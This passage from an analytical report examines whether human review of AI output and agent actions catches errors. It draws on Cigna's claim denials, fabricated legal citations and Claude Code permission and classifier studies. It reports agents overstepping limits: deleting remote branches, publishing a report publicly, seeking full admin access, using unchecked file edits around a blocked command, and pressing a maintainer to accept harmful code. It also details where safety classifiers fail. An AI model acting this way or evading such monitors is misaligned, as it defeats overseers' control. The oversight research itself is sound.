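Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent needs attention, judgement and knowledge of the task. When people hand their work to AI, they use these abilities less. The abilities weaken, and people approve the agent's work more readily. Developers may then treat the approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. That training would reward whatever a tired person accepts, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim, which would make the agent harder to supervise.

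The most direct evidence for the middle step of this argument comes from *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Spatola summarises his own experiments, in which people who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more over time than people whom the system helped to deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the more reliant people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The paper is an opinion article and gives no figures, so it does not show how large the effect was.

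| Step in the argument | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People stop paying attention | More misses and more mind wandering when targets are rare | The same happens with long texts and agents' actions |
| Skill declines | Worse unaided detection in Poland, no clear change in Norway | The loss lasts and extends to other kinds of work |
| Reliance weakens error detection | An effect in Spatola's experiments | Months of real supervision have the same effect |
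| Approvals train models to avoid scrutiny | People prefer and trust models that flatter them | Deployed agents become harder to supervise in this way |

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who supervised it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were not checking anyone's work, and brain connectivity is at best an indirect sign of whether someone would catch an error. The paper's claim that overseeing itself does the damage is therefore a hypothesis. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people who work with AI every day may become less fit to supervise it.

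Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent's user has to authorise actions rather than evaluate documents, as a search engine's user does, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian results give the objection a little support, at least for skill. They don't answer the concern about attention, because a better agent makes fewer errors, which makes reviewing its work duller.

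Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs can help, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely and that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgment. More information also doesn't help a reviewer who has already worked too long.

A proper test would measure how well reviewers catch planted errors when they start the job and again after six months, and compare them with colleagues who did the same work without AI. If the reviewers got worse and their colleagues didn't, the strong claim would be much more credible.

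### What the organisation rewards

The way a job is set up may lead even an alert, skilled reviewer to approve everything. The simplest cause is a quota that reviewers can meet only by skipping checks.

A subtler cause is that objecting is often more unpleasant for the reviewer than approving. A reviewer who stops a correct draft has to explain the delay, but one who passes a faulty draft may never hear about it. In the threshold formula, the reviewer replaces L and H with how unpleasant each kind of mistake is for them. If 10% of drafts are faulty and a false alarm is five times as unpleasant for the reviewer as a miss, the reviewer's best policy misses 82% of errors, up from 54% when the two are equally unpleasant. Spatola makes a similar argument about public agencies, where time pressure and productivity targets can make it reasonable for an official to defer to the system.

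Mitchell and colleagues add that the person supervising an agent is often the person who wants the task finished. Every question the user asks about the agent's plan delays their own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having someone who does not benefit from the output give the approval.

Sometimes the reviewer has no real power to refuse. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on American federal agencies, warns that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language model applications and concluded that authors commonly call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

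However, some reviewers still object when there are obstacles. The child welfare staff described earlier rejected faulty risk scores even though they needed a supervisor's permission, probably because their own information made the effort seem worthwhile.

### Insurance claims signed off in bulk

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A program called PxDx, which was not a language model, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, one of the company's doctors signed the denial. According to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

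Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 claim decisions over two months. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours and required more than 40 doctors working full time for those two months. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that the doctors did not open patients' files and could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds.

Cigna objected that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive services, did not involve AI, and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The review times show that the doctors could not have exercised medical judgement on each claim, but they do not show how many denials were wrong, since a simple rule may be right most of the time.

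The procedure let doctors sign denials without opening the files, so the psychological causes aren't needed to explain this. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would have faced few challenges to the wrong denials they signed. Training them to resist automation bias would have accomplished very little.

### Court filings with invented citations

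Lawyers who submit a language model's text to a court are in a much better position to check it. They have the expertise to judge it and the authority to change every word, they can look up a case in minutes, and they are personally liable for what they sign. Invented citations still appear in their filings often enough to show that accountability alone doesn't make people check.

The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and received several court decisions that did not exist. He asked the chatbot whether they were real, and it generated a reassuring answer. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

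The problem continued after the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025. Many of them involve filings by people who represented themselves, not by lawyers. The database can't be used to work out how common the problem is, because it omits invented citations that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers checked properly.

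Checks can be skipped even when several lawyers work on a filing, as two decisions from 2025 show. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief without verifying it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawyer added citations invented by ChatGPT to motions that a colleague had drafted, and the lawyers who signed them did not check the citations. A federal judge in Alabama considered a fine too weak and instead publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

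In both, each person could assume that someone else had done the checking. The errors were also hard to spot because an invented citation has the same form as a real one. For most of their careers, these lawyers had no reason to suspect that a colleague's citation did not exist. A heavy penalty does little to make people check if they think there is nothing to find. Liability may still make many other lawyers careful, but the database cannot show how many.

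### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an idea similar to the "liability sponge". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. This person is usually the one closest to the accident, even if they had limited control over it.

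One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts centred on pilot error neglect how automation had changed the pilots' skills and the situation they faced. That situation was much like the emergency Bainbridge described in 1983.

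Elish's point does not fit every failed review. The lawyers chose to use a chatbot and could have checked every citation, so the courts had good reason to hold them responsible. A clerk whose employer requires a thousand approvals a day has far less control. The Cigna doctors fall somewhere in between. They could have opened a file or refused to sign, but only by working against a process their employer had built for speed.

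Blaming the reviewer also removes pressure to fix the process. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for approving a bad reply and leaves the workload unchanged, the next nurse will probably make the same mistake. The incident also appears to be one person's lapse, which makes the human check look more effective than it is.

### Signs that nobody is really checking

An auditor, regulator or court can often recognise empty review from records alone. The simplest sign is time per item. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word draft takes 75 seconds to read, before any comparison with a medical record or source, so reviewers who typically approve one in five seconds are not reading the drafts. A few long reviews can hide hundreds of instant ones in an average, so an auditor should ask for the whole distribution. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay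 the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex.

Another sign is an override rate far below the known error rate. If an independent audit finds that 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers change or reject only 0.5%, they catch at most 10% of the wrong drafts, even if every intervention was justified. An override rate that matches the error rate does not show that review works, because reviewers may be changing the wrong drafts or the wrong parts of them, as happened when physicians edited patient messages and left the planted errors in place.

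Planting errors in the model's output is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport security services already project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A few planted errors can be informative if the reviewer misses enough of them. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss five independent planted ones in a row only about 1% of the time. The planted errors must resemble those the model actually makes, and somebody must remove any the reviewer misses before they reach a customer or patient.

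Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever is measured. A reviewer who knows the employer records review time can leave the draft open and do something else. It is harder to catch planted errors without reading the draft, provided reviewers cannot tell them from real ones.

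## What changes when the model acts instead of advising?

An agent's faulty command can delete a database before anyone has seen it, whereas a faulty draft does no harm until someone sends it or acts on it. An agent's supervisor therefore has to judge actions before the agent takes them, often dozens of times in one session. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from coding agents.

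### How an agent asks for permission

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user describes a task and the model proposes an action. With manual approval, the software immediately carries out harmless actions such as reading files, but before it runs a command or changes a file, it shows the proposed action and waits for the user to approve or refuse. If the user approves, the software performs the action and passes the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. The user is in the loop, in the strict sense, at every step that needs approval.

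Each approval prompt shows one step, but the danger often lies in how the steps connect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The listing was harmless, and a user approving it would have learned nothing about the deletion. The deletion also looked like a sensible way to do what the user had asked, unless the user noticed that it affected the server as well as their own computer. An agent can also write a script in one step and run it several steps later, when a user who has forgotten what it contains can approve it without knowing what it will do.

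Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, a run of 50 steps has no mistakes only about 60% of the time. A user who has just approved a sound step has good reason to trust the next one, but much less reason to trust the whole run. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to judge a single step properly, the user must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the current state of the work, and that present interfaces are not designed to help with this.

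Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many also take steps to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had created a standing permission for some type of command, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

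Most of the actions are safe and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading. Someone has to plant dangerous actions among the safe ones to test whether users still notice them.

### What happened when the command was dangerous

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the harmless one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

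The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic classifier, a program built on a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

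Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the human or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, and the human alone 13.6%. Adding the human to the classifier therefore stops about one more dangerous command per 175 sessions, even though every session contained one, and the human has to answer all the prompts in those sessions.

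Two checks work best together when they miss different things, but the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. At that rate, they would have blocked 17 of the 116 commands that it allowed, but they blocked only 6. Perhaps the danger in those 116 commands was harder to detect.

A catch rate of 13.6% is slightly below that of the weaker reviewer in the decision rule's worked example, where using that reviewer was not the best choice at any level of harm. The early catch rate of 17% suggests that fewer prompts alone would not help much. A rare prompt that also explained why the action looked risky might get more attention, but the study did not test one.

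### How far to trust the result

This is Anthropic's study of its own product, published in the announcement that made the product the default. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which is some protection, but Anthropic does not explain who chose the dangerous commands or how. It also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test of an older version, on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests that the catch rate does not come from blocking everything.

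The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data of their own to lose, so they may well have read less carefully than people whose own work was at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated and encountered dangerous commands more often than in ordinary use, which probably made them more careful than usual. Nobody has measured the size of these opposing effects. Sampling error is a minor concern, at about two percentage points either way.

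The fall from 17% to 5% needs more caution than the main result. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, research on rare errors and attention gives reason to expect a decline.

Besides the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade the harm in each session and judge whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

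These figures are weaker evidence, because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own account of three customers, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off automatic mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, so they would look worse even if the manual and automatic checks were equally good.

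### Where the classifier fails

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that persuasive text could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, a protection that human reviewers don't have. A quick filter first checks each action and errs on the side of blocking it. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

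Anthropic's engineers had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It let about nine of them (17%) through, though with so few cases the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change does not clearly authorise overwriting its history on the server.

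Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not, and judged 253 resulting actions one by one. The system let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
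|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4%, measured on other actions |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | 81% | Not reported in the summary |
| Ji and colleagues, the 160 actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Part of the problem was that the classifier does not check edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that programmers can review and reverse them later. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions. When an agent could not find the command it needed for a clean-up task, it often achieved the same effect with an unchecked file edit.

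Even among the actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones (last row of the table), so it separated the two no better than chance. Ji and colleagues stress that they chose hard cases, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's figures for everyday use. They tested the system as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. They did not test people on the same tasks.

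In such cases, the user has the clear advantage of knowing what they meant. Neither the agent nor the classifier can tell from "clean up old branches" whether to delete the remote ones, but the user can answer at once. A good time to involve a person is therefore when a request doesn't specify the extent of an irreversible action. The question needs to be about that extent, because a user who sees only a command and an approval button may not realise there is anything to decide.

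In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the classifier, but Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes the problem is solved.

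The 720 attacks are also weak evidence about the classifier, though they are good evidence about the models. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Willison would rather restrict what an agent can reach, so that a successful trick does little damage.

### Approving the plan instead of the steps

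Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of individual permission requests. People can evidently still refuse an agent, and the difference suggests that their judgement is more useful for reviewing what the agent should do than for reviewing each command.

The differences between a plan and a command may explain this. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and describes the whole task in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they want. A command comes in the middle of other work, and the user may need technical knowledge to interpret it. Refusing it also interrupts a task that seems to be going well.

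But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch flawed plans. A user may reject a sound plan because it is more elaborate than the task needs, or because seeing it gave them a better idea. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands do. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to plant serious flaws in plans, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many users noticed.

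An agent can also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Anthropic describes cases from its own offices where that would have been a mistake. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to take a role with full administrative control. A plan to upload the report or set up read-only access would have looked fine. The classifier stopped both actions when the agent attempted them.

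So approving a plan can settle the aim and limits of the work, but something else has to check that the agent keeps to them. xAI's *Plan mode*, part of the documentation for a rival coding tool, describes this separation. Users can let the tool approve all its own steps, but those settings do not skip the plan review.

### The automatic check becomes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in automatic mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By 12 November, automatic mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval remained the default in a few settings, including one for health data. In October, Anthropic also announced the change for most of its other Claude apps.

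The user still makes some of the decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. Like other forms of escalation, this doesn't catch the dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, because the user isn't asked about them.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves, although it has just reported that people catch little. An engineer who turns to manual approval for one delicate change may catch far more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured it. Such an engineer knows which systems matter and answers only a few prompts, while the testers were partway through routine work on somebody else's code.

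Using both checks together would probably be best for such work. If the engineer caught 60% of the commands that the classifier missed, the share that got through would fall from 11% to about 4%. In Claude Code, however, the classifier replaces the approval prompts, so a user who returns to manual approval loses the classifier and is worse off than before if they then approve commands out of habit.

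Vorwerck also describes people who keep control over actions that affect others. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets the agent write all his code unprompted but checks its comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set the agent not to send messages or emails on its own approval. Both chose a small class of actions where mistakes are hard to undo and the recipients are people they know.

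### From approving to interrupting

Many users had already stopped approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from early 2026. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners.

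Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, these users have moved from being in the loop to being on it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that users interrupt more during complex tasks, which suggests that they choose, to some extent, where to focus their attention.

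The higher rate of interruptions does not show that experienced users supervise more. A beginner who dislikes a proposed action refuses it at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be replacing refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, so the figures don't show how any one person changed. The figures also cover only how often people stepped in, so they can't be used to judge whether that was often enough.

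Interrupting an agent works well when it is drifting in the wrong direction and the user can have it redo the last ten minutes, but not for a deletion or a payment, which is over before anyone can react. It also requires somebody to be watching. An engineer at Nuro usually has three or four sessions open and looks in when he needs to. He once left an agent working from ten in the evening until five in the morning, and his main check on that run was reviewing the finished work the next day.

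### Reviewing what the agents have finished

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer can judge related changes together, and much of the supervision that agents no longer get while they work now happens at this stage. Reviewers also have more work than before. Anthropic reports that teams using automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that chose it may have been more productive anyway.

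*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how reviewers cope. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

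| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Because there were more reviewers, the total number of reviews with comments grew, but far more slowly than the amount of code.

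Percentages understate how much unreviewed code this produces, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and those that no other person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop, because their measures would miss hidden defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The lost reviews may have contributed little, or the automated reviewers may have made up for them. But a company that reads less of its code may also take longer to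 find problems in it.

The study covered one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not assign the tools at random, but the link with volume is fairly convincing. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. This suggests that reviewers let code through because they had too much to review overall, not because AI had written it.

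*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows a similar pattern in public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% before such tools were in use to below 30%. These developers already worked with less review than others, so the agents cannot account for the whole gap.

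Even a recorded review may not be an independent check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests received no review. When people did take part, they were often steering the agent towards a better result rather than assessing the code as an outsider would. Someone steering the agent wants the change merged and has followed the agent's reasoning from the start, so they are badly placed to notice what they and the agent both missed.

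A reviewer with no stake in an agent's task can stop a harmful action. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent pressed a maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. The maintainer had not given the agent its task and had nothing to gain from its success. They also had the authority to reject the change, and were judging a single proposal rather than the latest in a long series of commands. This one case does not show how often reviewers catch harmful actions, and AISI warns that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

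## What makes human review work better?

Before choosing a remedy, a deployer has to find out what is stopping its reviewers from catching or correcting errors. A doctor who overlooks an error because she is tired needs different help from a clerk whose objections nobody acts on. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that human oversight is effective at reducing a system's risks only if the overseer meets four conditions.

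### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Suppose a language model reads a forty-page benefit claim and writes a one-page summary for a caseworker to check. The summary wrongly puts the family's income above the limit because the model counted a one-time payment of back wages as monthly pay.

| Condition | Meaning | What the caseworker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the outcome | Corrections that reach the payment system |
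| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the situation | The payslips, the income rule and time to read both |
| Self-control | The reviewer can choose an action and carry it out | Enough rest to stay attentive on the sixtieth claim |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to do the job properly | No reason to prefer a closed case to a correct one |

An office can fail to meet any of these conditions without noticing. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but change nothing. The caseworker would have a pseudo-option if she could edit the summary but the payment software still used the model's original figure. People who lack power may also feel they know less. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their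 own actions and a drone crash.

Intentions depend partly on how the office organises the job. If managers judge the caseworker by how many claims she closes, careful checking works against her interest. A duty to justify decisions can make people more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. An office could avoid this by asking for the same short note on approvals and overrides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing such jobs, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though such work can't stop a reviewer who means harm.

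Sterz and colleagues require power, knowledge and self-control for moral responsibility too. By that standard, a caseworker whose corrections never reach the payment system is not morally responsible for the wrong decision, even if her name is on it.

This argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition a reviewer needs, because that depends on the task. It still helps identify what a remedy can't fix. The remedies researchers have tested mostly improve a reviewer's knowledge or attention. None helps a caseworker who lacks the authority to change a decision or who would miss her quota by checking, so the office should deal with those problems first.

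### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can accept a system's answer. Doctors used similar methods before AI advice was common, such as checklists and a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

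In some rounds, participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In rounds with forcing, they saw the advice only after giving an initial answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button to request it. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
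| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered success from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. That drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy by two or three percentage points with an AI that was right 90% of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection.

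Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, recording a judgement first made no difference overall and seemed to do harm after the system had failed completely.

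Delaying the advice can also reduce its benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

The kind of thinking reviewers do also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. These results are relevant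 to approving agents' plans, although a flawed writing plan is much less dangerous than a flawed plan to change a database.

Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though they worked less well. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An office that chooses a design by staff preference may therefore pick a weak one. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't.

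Forcing is most promising when it targets one important fact that the reviewer can establish independently. The caseworker could enter the family's monthly income from the payslips before the summary appears, which would expose the error about back wages. If she had to summarize all forty pages herself, there would be little reason to have the tool.

### Warnings about accuracy and confidence

A system can also signal to reviewers which outputs to distrust. The best test of this with a fairly recent language model is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests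 and a traffic-light signal for the case at hand.

According to the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This main outcome is an average over all six cases and doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors, so some of the gain may have come from better use of sound advice. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it would be about 15 points per case, roughly half the drop in scores that planted errors seem to have caused in the earlier Pakistani trial. The confidence interval includes effects too small to matter much.

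The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show which one helped. A confidence figure may not be enough by itself. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both the AI's stated confidence and its explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice, because people had inserted them and GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might share some of its misconceptions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites research which found that models recognise and favour their own output.

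Even so, this remedy is cheap and has worked in a randomised trial with doctors, which is not true of most of the others. An office that wants to copy it should first check whether its red lights appear on the model's real errors.

### Explanations that shorten the check

Showing reviewers the model's reasoning can make their review better or worse. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch.

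This suggests that the benefits office should judge an explanation by how easily the caseworker can use it to check the model's answer. If a note says that the income figure comes from the March payslip and highlights the line, she can find the error in seconds. Three paragraphs on why the family probably doesn't qualify still leave her with forty pages to read, and they make a wrong conclusion seem better supported.

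Spitzer and colleagues compared types of explanation in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format of the output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no model | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
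|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the leading one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors recognise errors. The last column only partly supports that conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, but no more often than those who saw a diagnosis alone. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the reasoning mostly made them more likely to accept correct answers.

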